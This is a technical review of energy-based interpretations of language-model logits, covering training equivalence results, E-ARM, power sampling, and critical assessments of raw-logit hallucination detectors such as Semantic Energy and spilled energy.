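Unlike cross-entropy, this loss constrains the common shift at the prompt, but it leaves the shift at every later context free. At the optimum, V(x) equals log Z(x), so the LSE at the prompt has a definite meaning. On six mathematics benchmarks, the method consistently beat two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, outscoring GRPO by an average of 1.3 percentage points. It also took 22.5% less training time and used 33% less GPU memory than PPO.

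### Conversion costs and training optima

Converting a language model's logits into local scores takes little compute. A text of T tokens requires T log-sum-exps over the vocabulary, which a computer can evaluate in parallel. For the 20-token text above, that is about a million terms in total. Converting an energy model into a language model takes far more compute, because it requires V for every context that could occur, and each V depends on all the ways the text could continue. The work grows exponentially with the length of the text.

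Training can avoid this conversion. Blondel and colleagues prove that if both kinds of model can represent any function, their lowest achievable average loss is the same, and the best language model defines the same distribution as the best energy model. The language model learns this distribution through "teacher forcing", predicting each token from the correct preceding tokens instead of from its own output. This doesn't require computing the exponential sum, because the frequencies of the next tokens in the training data already reflect how real texts continue.

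If the logits differ from the exact ones by at most ε in every context, the divergence between the two distributions over texts of T tokens is at most 2Tε. For 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, that is 20, which guarantees very little. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, gives a tighter bound when errors are small. It limits each step's contribution to ε²/2, so the total in this example is at most 0.05. Both bounds require the error to be small in every context, including contexts that never appear in the training data, and this is harder to achieve.

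Blondel and colleagues tested the theory on texts short enough to list in full: 4,096 texts of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, and 65,536 texts of eight tokens from a vocabulary of four. They trained transformers with 3,633 or 76,609 parameters, using the exact loss over all texts. The energy model and the language model reached the same minimum, and their loss curves nearly coincided throughout training. Both had the same best learning rate, though the language model was slightly less sensitive to the choice of rate. The language model's logits also approached those computed from the energy model by the formula q = r + V.

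In one setting, the target distribution put nearly all its probability on a single text. The two distributions still matched, but the logits did not, because large changes in logits barely affect probabilities close to 0 or 1. The targets in these experiments were a Zipf distribution, in which a few texts are common and most are rare, and the softmax of random numbers. Neither requires a model to compute a rule's consequences many tokens ahead, so the experiments confirm the algebra but don't test planning.

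### Does this mean that language models plan?

According to the conference summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, a model that learns to predict the next word perfectly is "acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". The logits in the two-token example reflect possible later tokens in the sense that the first-step logit of b is high only because a good continuation exists.

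This claim depends on the words "perfectly" and "as if." The exact probability of a next token is, by definition, the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that continue with it, so any perfect predictor has this property, even a lookup table that performs no search. The theorem doesn't establish how a network computes its logits. It also concerns the continuations that are common in the training data, which need not serve any goal.

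The result answers an earlier criticism of next-token training, that teacher forcing is inherently short-sighted and can't teach a model to plan. Blondel and colleagues reply that the objective has the right minimum, so failures to plan must come from the difficulty of reaching it. They acknowledge that this difficulty may be serious. An energy model can score a finished text using context in both directions, whereas a language model has to process it from left to right and compress all possible futures into V. They also cite a theorem that a transformer of this kind can approximate the exact logits as closely as desired, but only if its internal vectors grow with the vocabulary.

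### Networks of limited size

In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove that for some distributions, complete texts are easy to score but next-token probabilities are intractable, so no network of reasonable size can compute them.

The reason is that checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. Imagine texts that state a logical formula and then assign true or false to each of its variables, where only assignments that satisfy the formula count as valid. For the formula

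(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)

the assignment true, true, false, true is valid, and an energy model can check this by going through the formula once. A language model has to choose A₁ before the rest of the assignment exists, so it needs to know which first values can still lead to a solution. If it knew this at every step, anyone could solve formulas by always picking a value with a positive probability. That problem is NP-complete, and computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm exists for it.

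Under the standard assumption that NP is not contained in P/poly, the number of parameters in such a language model would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. More training data or computation wouldn't help. Lin and colleagues prove an even stronger result: for some sets of texts whose membership is easy to check, no standard autoregressive model of moderate size gives a positive probability to exactly those texts. They compare four kinds of model:

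| Model | Moderate size | Fast scoring | Fast sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | yes | yes | yes |
| Energy-based | yes | yes | no |
| Autoregressive with hidden variables | yes | no | yes |
| Lookup table | no | yes | yes |

The equivalence of Blondel and colleagues holds for unrestricted functions, which amount to the lookup table in the last row. With networks of limited size, energy models can represent more distributions than language models can, but producing a valid text from an energy model still requires a difficult search.

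The theorem is about the worst case as texts get longer, so it doesn't show that next-token predictors can't model ordinary prose. The third row may also be relevant to models that write out their reasoning before answering. For these models, the probability of an answer is a sum over possible chains of reasoning, much like a sum over hidden variables. Blondel and colleagues name the effect of such reasoning on what language models can express as an important open direction.

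### Training the free shift in text models

Wang, Che and colleagues (2022), in *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better*, apply JEM's central idea to text. Their method, E-ARM, uses the common shift of the logits to score the context. For a context s and next token y, the model's joint probability is

p(s,y) = p_LM(s) · exp q(s,y) / Z

where p_LM(s) is the language model's ordinary probability for the context. Summing over y gives p(s) = p_LM(s) · exp V(s) / Z, so V(s) corrects the probability of the context. If the fit were perfect, V(s) would equal log p_data(s) − log p_LM(s) plus a constant. It would be high for contexts that are more common in real text than in the model's own output, and the same for every context if the language model were already perfect. This V is a measure of the language model's errors and has nothing to do with the value of future tokens.

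As in JEM, training contrasts real data with samples from the model. Here the language model generates the samples itself, and Wang and colleagues weight each one by exp V(s) divided by the average of exp V(s). They first train with cross-entropy alone, because samples from an untrained network are useless for comparison. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, adding the new loss worked best after 10 or 15 passes over the data, depending on the network.

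A main motivation for E-ARM was exposure bias. A language model learns from correct contexts but continues its own text when generating, so an early mistake can lead to a context that did not occur in training. E-ARM trains on the model's own output, which should reduce this mismatch.

The main alternative is a residual energy model, which leaves the language model unchanged. A second network computes an energy E for the whole text, and the model multiplies the language model's probability for that text by exp(−E). To generate text, one draws several candidates from the language model and picks among them according to their energies. The table compares the two methods by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. Perplexities appear as ranges where the global denominator has to be estimated.

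| Model | CC-News | Toronto Books | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 18.29 | 17.57 | 30.56 |
| E-ARM | 15.78 | 17.10 | 29.94 |
| E-ARM, choosing among candidates | 15.63–15.67 | 16.89–16.93 | 29.81–29.84 |
| Residual energy model | 15.57–15.58 | 16.98–17.00 | 29.88–29.93 |

With half the parameters, E-ARM did about as well as the residual model. (The text of the paper gives the gain on CC-News as 0.51, but the table shows 2.51.) Most of the gain appears in the second row, where the model generates text in the ordinary way and the common shift has no effect on its predictions. The extra loss must therefore have improved the shared weights, much as joint training improved calibration in classifiers. Using the energy to choose among candidates added only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

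E-ARM raised the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 31.92 to 32.54 in translation between English and three other languages. The gain shrank to 0.34 when both the baseline and E-ARM also used label smoothing, beam search and scheduled sampling (an older remedy for exposure bias).

### Temperature per token and per text

Temperature also has two meanings, depending on whether normalization is local or global. Language model software divides the logits by T at each step. Sharpening the distribution over whole texts instead requires raising the probability of each complete text to a power α = 1/T and normalizing once. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls the result the power distribution and proves that it differs from ordinary low-temperature sampling.

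Suppose a model can produce only four texts. One begins with "a" and has probability 0.4, and the other three begin with "b" and have probability 0.2 each.

| Text | Original | Token temperature 0.5 | Whole text, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| bc | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| bd | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| be | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Lowering the token temperature here makes the most probable text less likely. At the first step, b has a total probability of 0.6 and a has 0.4. Squaring these gives 0.36 and 0.16, which raises b's share. The power distribution squares the probability of each text before adding, so b's three texts get 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 in total and a's single text gets 0.4² = 0.16. At a token temperature of zero, the model would always begin with b and never produce its most probable text, which begins with a.

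Token temperature and the power distribution differ in how they treat V in the conversion formula. Token temperature multiplies the whole logit by α, giving αr + αV. The power distribution multiplies only the local scores r by α, then recomputes V from the sharpened continuations. Recomputing V requires the same exponential sum as converting an energy model into a language model.

Karan and Du therefore sample approximately with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only needs ratios of probabilities. It works as follows:

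1. Generate a stretch of text.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Accept or reject the rewrite according to its probability relative to the old version.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then extend the text and start again.

If the model samples the new ending at temperature 1, the acceptance probability is the ratio of the new ending's probability to the old one's, raised to the power α − 1 and capped at 1. With α = 4, the algorithm always accepts an ending twice as likely as the old one, and accepts one that is half as likely 12.5% of the time.

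The method needs no training and no reward. Karan and Du reported that it did nearly as well as GRPO-trained models on mathematics problems, beat them on some other tasks, including programming, and gave more varied answers. They took this as evidence that base models reason much better than ordinary sampling shows. The power distribution is the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning when the reward is the reference model's own log probability and β = 1/(α − 1), so the method can help only where more likely texts are also better.

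Later work made the sampling faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the repeated rewriting with an approximation that generates the text in a single pass, and reports that this is more than 10 times faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many candidate texts in parallel. It was 7 to 40 times faster than Metropolis–Hastings and did at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that a lack of variety can hurt methods that draw several answers, since repeated samples may give the same wrong answer.

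*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (October 2026) disputes the explanation for the gains. It finds that the Metropolis–Hastings and parallel samplers search for likely texts rather than converging to the power distribution. Fine-tuning models to follow the power distribution faithfully gave modest improvements that varied between models, and response length sometimes degenerated. Generating several answers and selecting the best did as well or better. The original accuracy gains may be real, but they are weak evidence that sharpening the distribution over whole texts improves reasoning.

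## Hallucination scores built on raw logits

The softmax cancels any shift common to all the logits, so the probability of a text doesn't depend on their overall level. Some researchers think this level reflects how much a language model has learned about the subject of a question. They build scores from raw logits, hoping to catch false answers that can't be detected from the model's probabilities.

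### Errors that repeat

In most of this work, a hallucination is any wrong answer. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, uses a language model to compare each response with reference answers and label it correct or hallucinated. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) target a narrower class they call confabulations, which are both arbitrary and incorrect. Their method relies on the fact that arbitrary answers tend to change when the question is asked again.

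To compute semantic entropy, we sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and take the entropy of the groups' probabilities. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Canada four times and it answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". These answers form three groups with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy is 1.04. If all four answers mean "Ottawa", they form one group and the entropy is zero. The entropy is also zero if all four mean "Toronto", even though that answer is wrong.

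Such repeated errors are common. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, sampled ten answers per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. All ten answers were identical for about 12% of the model's hallucinations. The share is higher if answers only have to agree in meaning. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found that the sampled answers all had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of hallucinated queries, depending on the dataset. Token probabilities can miss these errors too, because a model can give every token of a false answer a high probability.

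### Semantic Energy

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, keep the sampling and the grouping but replace the entropy. The energy of a token is its negated raw logit, −z. The method averages this energy over the T tokens of each answer, adds up the averages within a group, and divides by the number n of all sampled answers:

U(group) = (1/n) Σ_answers (1/T) Σ_t (−z_t)

A low U indicates a reliable answer. The sum is divided by n, not by the size of the group, so U equals the group's share of the samples times its average energy. If the average logit is 20, a group with all five samples has U = −20 and a group with two of the five has U = −8. U therefore depends on agreement between samples, as semantic entropy does.

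The new score matters most when all the samples agree. Here are three invented questions, each with five samples that mean the same thing. The logits, LSEs and log probabilities are averages over the answers' tokens.

| Question | Logit | LSE | Log probability | Semantic entropy | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −25.0 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 25.1 | −0.8 | 0 | −24.3 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 19.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −19.0 |

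Semantic entropy can't tell the questions apart, but U ranks the first answer as the most reliable and the third as the least. The reasons differ, as one can see by splitting the energy of a token into two parts:

−z = F − log p

Question 2 has a higher energy than question 1 because the model gave its tokens a lower probability. Any score based on token probabilities would also reflect this. Question 3 has the same token probabilities as question 1 and differs only in F. If raw logits contain information that probabilities lack, it must be in F.

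### The reported gain

Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B on English trivia questions (TriviaQA) and Chinese factual questions (CSQA). The last two columns cover only questions whose samples all fell into one group.

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Semantic Energy, AUROC | Semantic Energy, one group | Wrong answers, one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 71.6 | 76.1 | 66.7 | 44% |
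| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 69.6 | 74.8 | 62.1 | 25% |
| ERNIE, CSQA | 77.4 | 80.2 | 58.9 | 23% |
| ERNIE, TriviaQA | 75.1 | 81.0 | 65.8 | 14% |

The gain over all questions averages 4.6 points. The headline improvement of more than 13 points is for the one-group subset, where semantic entropy is zero for every question and so has an AUROC of 50, the same as guessing. An AUROC of 59 to 67 is also of limited practical use, because a detector that accepts 95% of the correct answers in this subset would still accept 80% to 88% of the wrong ones.

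A larger problem is that semantic entropy is the only baseline. The decomposition above shows that a plain average of log probabilities would also vary within the subset, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the gain comes from the raw logits or just from using token-level information. Pawar and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation. Their TopK score combines the entropy of the most likely next tokens with how much the model's confidence varies between samples, and it needs only log probabilities. Among questions with a single group, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinated answers than for correct ones on six of seven datasets. The scores still overlapped considerably, with 21% to 56% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, scoring below the median correct answer.

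Ma and colleagues also compared their score with the energy of a single response and found that grouping helped significantly. But grouping both averages out differences between individual answers and brings in each group's share of the samples, which semantic entropy already uses.

### Does logit size measure knowledge?

Semantic Energy is based on the premise that large logits indicate adequate training on a subject. Ma and colleagues support this premise with the 2020 work on out-of-distribution images and with *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence*, which treats logits as counts of evidence. But cross-entropy does not constrain a constant added to every logit. Adding 6 to every logit at every step of question 3 would lower its U from −19 to −25, matching question 1, without changing the model's output.

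Their derivation deals with this by replacing the softmax denominator with a sum over every token that could come next in the real world, including tokens outside the model's vocabulary, and assuming that this larger sum is the same at every step. The network has no logits for tokens outside its vocabulary, so neither the model nor its training determines that sum. If the ordinary softmax denominator were constant instead, raw logits would equal log probabilities plus a constant, and would rank the questions in the one-group subset exactly as log probabilities do.

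Even adding the same constant to all of a model's logits, for all texts, can change which answer the method ranks as more reliable. Suppose the earlier groups of five and two samples have an average logit of 20, and 30 is subtracted from every logit. The average energy is now +10, so the group of five has U = 10 and the group of two has U = 4, and the minority answer counts as the more reliable one. This could happen in practice, because if z-loss holds F close to zero, the logit of a chosen token is close to its log probability, which is never positive.

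Ma and colleagues concede that logits "are not strictly equivalent to energy" and behave like energies only because of how networks are initialized and regularized. (Cross-entropy ignores a constant shift in the logits, not their scale as they say, since multiplying the logits changes the loss.) This is a reasonable concession, but it makes the premise an empirical claim about particular models. The overall level of the logits may track knowledge in Qwen3 but not in a model with a different optimizer or a cap on its logits.

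*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends this premise to models whose logits are not public. It argues that the softmax removes an absolute scale of evidence, and it recovers that scale by having a second, open model imitate the original model's responses. But the scale comes from the imitator's logits, and matching another model's text does not constrain their level, so it is hard to see how that level could measure what the original model knows.

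A simple, direct test is to score the same answers with both raw logits and log probabilities. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) ranks scientific hypotheses both by the negated logits of their tokens and by the usual negative log-likelihood, to check whether conclusions depend on the softmax. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) includes the mean, maximum and minimum raw logit of the answer tokens among its baselines for hallucination detection, alongside scores based on probabilities.

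### Choosing a layer by its free energy

Free energy can also help choose the next token instead of judging a finished answer. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (Liu, Deng and Zach, 2025) applies this to models that answer questions about images, where a typical hallucination is an object that isn't in the picture. Normally the output matrix turns only the last layer's hidden state into logits. This method applies the matrix to every layer's hidden state, computes F for each, and takes the next token from the layer with the lowest F. It requires no training and only one pass through the network.

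The main test, POPE, consists of questions about whether a given object is in the image, and the right answer is "yes" half the time. Over three models and nine settings, accuracy averaged 4.8 percentage points higher than with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The gain was 8.2 points for mPLUG-Owl2, 4.4 for LLaVA-1.5 and 1.8 for InstructBLIP.

Most of the improvement seems to come from correcting a bias towards answering "yes". The table gives three of the nine settings for LLaVA-1.5. The absent objects in the questions are chosen at random in the first setting, are common objects in the second, and often appear with the pictured objects in the third.

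| Images and absent objects | "Yes" answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | 49.6% → 40.7% | 89.4% → 87.5% |
| A-OKVQA, common | 65.0% → 51.3% | 79.9% → 84.7% |
| GQA, associated | 76.6% → 58.1% | 69.4% → 79.6% |

The method makes the model output "no" more often. This improves results where greedy decoding outputs "yes" too often and worsens them where its answers were already balanced. Simply requiring more confidence for a "yes" answer might have a similar effect.

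It is also doubtful that free energy identifies the most reliable layer for each question, because the method nearly always picks the second-last layer. The published pseudocode applies the output matrix directly to each hidden state, whereas these models normally rescale the last hidden state first. Since longer hidden-state vectors tend to lower the free energy, the method could choose a layer just because its vectors are long. The natural control would be to always decode from the second-last layer.

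The results for free-form captions were mixed. With LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions that mention at least one absent object fell from 17.8% to 12.2%, but the share of absent objects among all those mentioned rose from 5.4% to 9.4%. Both changes can happen together if the captions mention fewer objects overall. InstructBLIP's results changed in the same directions. Liu, Deng and Zach suggest that the second share got worse because training directly supervises only the last layer.

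### Free energy in agent training

The clearest sign that token free energy carries usable information comes from a different application, training language models as agents. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes out some reasoning and then an action, such as a move in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, action tokens made up about 4% of the output, but only they affect the game.

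He, Zhu and colleagues sampled a group of attempts from each starting position and measured how much the reward varied between them. A high variance means the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so it has something to learn. They then computed F at every token with a frozen copy of the original model. The average F of the action tokens had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the reward variance. The correlation was close to zero for the reasoning tokens and for all tokens together.

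Their training method, ActFocus, gives each reasoning token a weight of 0.1 in the loss. Each action token gets a weight between 1 and 1.5, which rises with its F relative to the other action tokens in the batch. With the training algorithm PPO, this weighting beat equal weights in all four environments and at both model sizes. With GRPO, it helped in most cases but lowered the final success rate on FrozenLake, a navigation task, from 12.5% to 6.8%.

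These gains combine two changes, one of which, the lower weight on reasoning, doesn't use energy. A comparison on WebShop, a simulated online store, helps separate their effects. The 3-billion-parameter model bought the right product in 22.7% of episodes when all tokens had equal weight. The table gives the success rates when reasoning has less weight and various signals set the weights of the action tokens.

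| Signal for the action tokens | Success |
|---|---|
| none | 29.7% |
| free energy | 36.7% |
| entropy of the next token | 30.9% |
| change in log probability since the start of training | 29.4% |
| negative log probability | 26.2% |

About half of the 14-point improvement came from the lower weight on reasoning and the other half from free energy. He, Zhu and colleagues attribute free energy's advantage over entropy to the logit level, which entropy discards. This may be right, but each figure comes from 256 test episodes and has a standard error of about 3 points. The 5.8-point gap between free energy and entropy is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, before counting any variation between training runs. Doubling the maximum bonus for action tokens raised success to 39.8%, but doubling the bonus again lowered success to 25.4%, less than with no signal.

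The correlation of 0.54 is more solid, though it comes from one game and one model. Free energy was higher in positions where the agent's success varied more. This kind of uncertainty differs from not knowing a fact, and the next-token probabilities may also capture it. Computing the same correlation for entropy would help settle whether the logit level matters.

### Independent comparisons

There is little evidence on these scores outside the papers that propose them. Li, Dai and Li include an energy score as a baseline for their own method, which fine-tunes a model to vary its answers more. They compute the score from the logits along the generated answer, but they don't specify whether they use F or the logits of the chosen tokens. The ranks below exclude their own method, and the set of baselines differs between models. The semantic entropy column gives their results before fine-tuning.

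| Model and dataset | Energy, AUROC | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Rank of energy among baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.679 | 0.745 | 5th of 7 |
| Mistral-7B, SQuAD | 0.667 | 0.708 | 2nd of 7 |
| Mistral-7B, NQ-Open | 0.603 | 0.657 | 5th of 7 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.691 | 0.778 | 4th of 8 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 0.588 | 0.705 | 8th of 8 |
| Llama 3 8B, NQ-Open | 0.645 | 0.676 | 6th of 8 |
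| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.725 | 0.732 | 3rd of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SQuAD | 0.591 | 0.692 | 5th of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQ-Open | 0.572 | 0.715 | 6th of 6 |

Semantic entropy beat energy in all nine cases, by an average of 7 points. For Qwen2.5, the paper also lists a "discrete" semantic entropy with different values, and that version beat energy too. Among methods that check whether several answers agree, energy beat a simple measure of word overlap in five of nine cases, but a version of SelfCheck, which prompts a model to judge whether the samples support the answer, beat energy in six. Trained probes are small classifiers that predict from a model's internal states whether an answer is correct. Energy roughly matched a probe that uses plain regression, but on Qwen2.5 it lost to the ICR Probe by 3 points on TriviaQA and by 15 to 17 on the other two datasets.

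For Llama 3, the same comparison includes perplexity, which uses only normalized token probabilities. Energy did better on TriviaQA (0.691 against 0.622), but perplexity did better on SQuAD (0.659 against 0.588) and NQ-Open (0.709 against 0.645). If raw logits held important extra information about truth, energy should do better more consistently. But the comparison doesn't include Semantic Energy itself, which also benefits from grouping several answers.

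OpenHalDet is much broader, with 16 detectors, 17 datasets and four main language models, but none of its detectors is a raw-logit energy score. It is still relevant because it tests the baseline that Semantic Energy had to beat. Averaged over the question-answering datasets, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 62.5 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
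| Perplexity | 76.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| SAPLMA (trained probe) | 81.0 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 74.0 |
| MIND (trained probe) | 77.5 | 78.4 | 75.4 | 78.3 |
| ICR Probe | 60.7 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 60.3 |

Perplexity beat semantic entropy by 5 to 13 points, whereas Semantic Energy beat semantic entropy by 3 to 6 points on its own test sets. An advantage over semantic entropy is therefore, by itself, weak evidence for raw logits. But rankings vary a great deal between studies. In the TriviaQA test of Li, Dai and Li, perplexity did far worse than semantic entropy. The ICR Probe led two of their three Qwen2.5 comparisons but is near the bottom here.

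Trained probes confirm one part of the intuition behind Semantic Energy, that a model's internal state can reveal errors even when all its samples agree. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the model's representation of the question alone. On TriviaQA, it beat semantic entropy for Qwen3 4B (0.888 against 0.844), tied with it for Gemma 3 4B, and did worse for Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B. Many of Qwen's answers had a semantic entropy of zero, and among these the probe often gave higher risk scores to the wrong ones. The probe had learned from answers labelled right or wrong which features of the internal state matter, whereas a raw-logit score has to rely on the level of the logits.

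## Spilled energy: the method, its results and its argument

Semantic Energy uses the level of the logits at each step, whereas spilled energy compares the levels at two consecutive steps. In *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026) define spilled energy as the gap between two numbers that they argue should be equal in a correct language model, and treat a large gap as a sign of error. The score did well on several question-answering benchmarks. However, the argument for equality is mistaken, so only those results support the method.

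### How the detector works

As before, q(s,y) is the logit of token y in context s, and V(s) is the LSE of all the logits in that context. Let s′ be the context after the model appends y. Then

spilled energy = q(s,y) − V(s′)

The first term comes from the step that produces y and the second from the step after it. Minut and colleagues also test the free energy at s′, −V(s′), as a detector of its own and call it marginal energy. The procedure is:

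1. Let the model answer the question.
2. Find the exact answer tokens, such as "Rome" in "The capital of Italy is Rome".
3. Compute the spilled energy of each of these tokens.
4. Take the minimum as the score of the whole answer.
5. Compare the score with a threshold.

The detector needs no training, but the second step can require another language model. If the possible answers form a fixed list, a text search finds them. For open questions, Minut and colleagues have Mistral-7B-Instruct extract the short answer, and drop the question if repeated attempts don't yield a phrase that occurs in the original response. Extraction succeeded for 87% to 94% of Mistral-Instruct's answers, depending on the dataset.

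The sign of the score is unclear. The printed definition of spilled energy is the logit energy minus the marginal energy, which equals V(s′) − q(s,y), but the expanded formula that follows is q(s,y) − V(s′). The conference slides by Minut and colleagues also define marginal energy with a plus sign on one slide and a minus sign on another.

The wrong sign would only reverse the ranking of one-token answers, but for longer answers it would also change which token determines the score. Suppose q(s,y) − V(s′) is −1 for the first token of an answer and −6 for the second. The minimum is −6, from the second token. With the opposite sign, the values are 1 and 6, so the minimum comes from the first token.

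Minut and colleagues write that errors have higher spilled energy. This fits V(s′) − q(s,y), because a wrong token usually has a low logit. But with that sign, taking the minimum over the answer's tokens selects the least suspicious one, which is an odd choice for a detector, so it is worth trying both signs when reimplementing the method.

### Planted arithmetic errors

The first experiment uses sums of 13-digit integers. Minut and colleagues made wrong answers by adding a random offset to the correct ones. The offset was 1,000 to 10,000 in the easy version, 100 to 1,000 in the medium version and 1 to 10 in the hard version. They scored the correct and wrong answers with versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Spilled energy separated right from wrong sums at all three levels, and its advantage over the raw logit was largest for the small offsets.

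These errors were planted rather than generated by the models. A model that can add gives the correct digits a high probability and a planted digit a low one. This makes a planted digit much easier to detect than a mistake that was probable enough for the model to generate. The natural baseline is therefore the log probability of the answer tokens, but the comparison includes only the raw logit and the marginal energy, neither of which is normalized.

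The same caution applies to the illustrations, which contrast "Rome" with "Sydney" as the capital of Italy and Leonardo da Vinci with Pablo Escobar as the painter of the Mona Lisa. The listed failures include subtler errors, such as naming Buzz Aldrin as the first person on the moon and AB positive as the universal donor's blood type. Minut and colleagues note that the score seems reliable on factual knowledge but sometimes works poorly on reasoning and numbers, despite the arithmetic results.

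### Nine benchmarks

The main experiment covers nine datasets: trivia questions (TriviaQA), questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA, with and without supporting text), questions about films (Movies), mathematics problems (Math), logical relations between sentences (MNLI), positive and negative film reviews (IMDB), and two tests of what a pronoun refers to (Winobias and Winogrande). The table gives the average AUROC in percent. The trained probes follow earlier work by Orgad and others. The logits column uses the maximum over the answer tokens, and the spilled energy column uses the minimum.

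| Model | Logits | Probes | Marginal energy, minimum | Marginal energy, maximum | Spilled energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 54.6 | 64.2 | 62.9 | 65.7 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3 | 56.9 | 62.8 | 57.7 | 59.4 | 68.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 63.4 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 53.7 | 77.5 |
| Mistral | 49.5 | 62.1 | 77.2 | 74.6 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 55.8 | – | 63.0 | 73.3 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B Instruct | 56.6 | – | 49.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 |

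Spilled energy had the best average on four of the six models, and marginal energy had the best on the other two, the base Mistral model and the smallest Gemma. A third score, spilled energy multiplied by the size of the marginal energy, did worse than plain spilled energy on every model. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave averages of only 51 to 56.

Minut and colleagues stress that instruction tuning improved spilled energy by 4.5 points for Llama and 3.6 for Mistral, whereas the logit baseline fell for Llama. They attribute the drop to overconfidence, but the logit baseline rose by 14 points for Mistral, so the drop isn't a general pattern.

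The probe column mostly measures how well a probe transfers to a dataset it wasn't trained on, because Minut and colleagues trained one probe per dataset and tested each on all nine. For Llama-3-Instruct, the probes average 64.2 overall and 61.4 without the nine cases where the training and test datasets match. In those nine cases they average 86.4, 13 points better than spilled energy. The next table breaks down the Llama-3-Instruct results.

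| Dataset | Spilled energy, minimum | Spilled energy, maximum | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA with context | 93.0 | 47.7 | 76 |
| Movies | 89.3 | 68.6 | 82 |
| TriviaQA | 87.1 | 47.5 | 84 |
| HotpotQA | 86.0 | 54.3 | 83 |
| MNLI | 74.0 | 56.4 | 91 |
| Math | 65.6 | 40.3 | 95 |
| Winobias | 60.7 | 38.4 | 93 |
| Winogrande | 55.1 | 45.0 | 78 |
| IMDB | 47.7 | 52.3 | 96 |

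On the four datasets at the top, spilled energy beats even the matching probe without using any labels, which is impressive if it holds up. On the datasets at the bottom, it is close to guessing, while the matching probes score between 78 and 96. On Winogrande, its AUROC is between 48 and 55 for all six models. A probe is therefore usually the better choice for a developer who has labelled examples from the intended application, and spilled energy is mainly of interest when there are none.

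The comparison with logits is less favorable to spilled energy than the averages suggest, because the two columns use different pooling methods. In a supplementary table, pooling the base Llama model's logits by the minimum raises their average from 56.9 to 72.6, above spilled energy's 68.7. Minut and colleagues don't report this figure for the other models, so it is unknown how much of spilled energy's lead over logits comes from pooling.

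AUROC also measures only the ranking within one dataset, but a detector in general use needs one threshold that works across datasets. For Llama-3-Instruct, the histograms of spilled energy run from about −1 to 7 on the arithmetic test and from about −50 to 0 on the nine benchmarks, so a threshold tuned on the arithmetic test would be useless on the benchmarks.

### Pooling and the length of the answer

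Taking the minimum score over an answer's tokens can make a detector sensitive to length. Suppose every token's score is a random draw from the same distribution and carries no information about truth. If wrong answers have three tokens and right answers have one, then when we compare a wrong answer with a right one, the lowest of the four scores belongs to the wrong answer three times out of four. The minimum then detects errors with an AUROC of 75%.

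Something like this may be happening in the published results. On IMDB, the AUROCs for the minimum and the maximum add up to exactly 100 for every score and model where both are reported. Each answer there is a single label. If that label is also a single token, the minimum and the maximum are the same number, and the two AUROCs can differ only if the evaluation reverses the direction of the score. Apparently, the evaluation treats either a low minimum and a high maximum as signs of error, or a high minimum and a low maximum.

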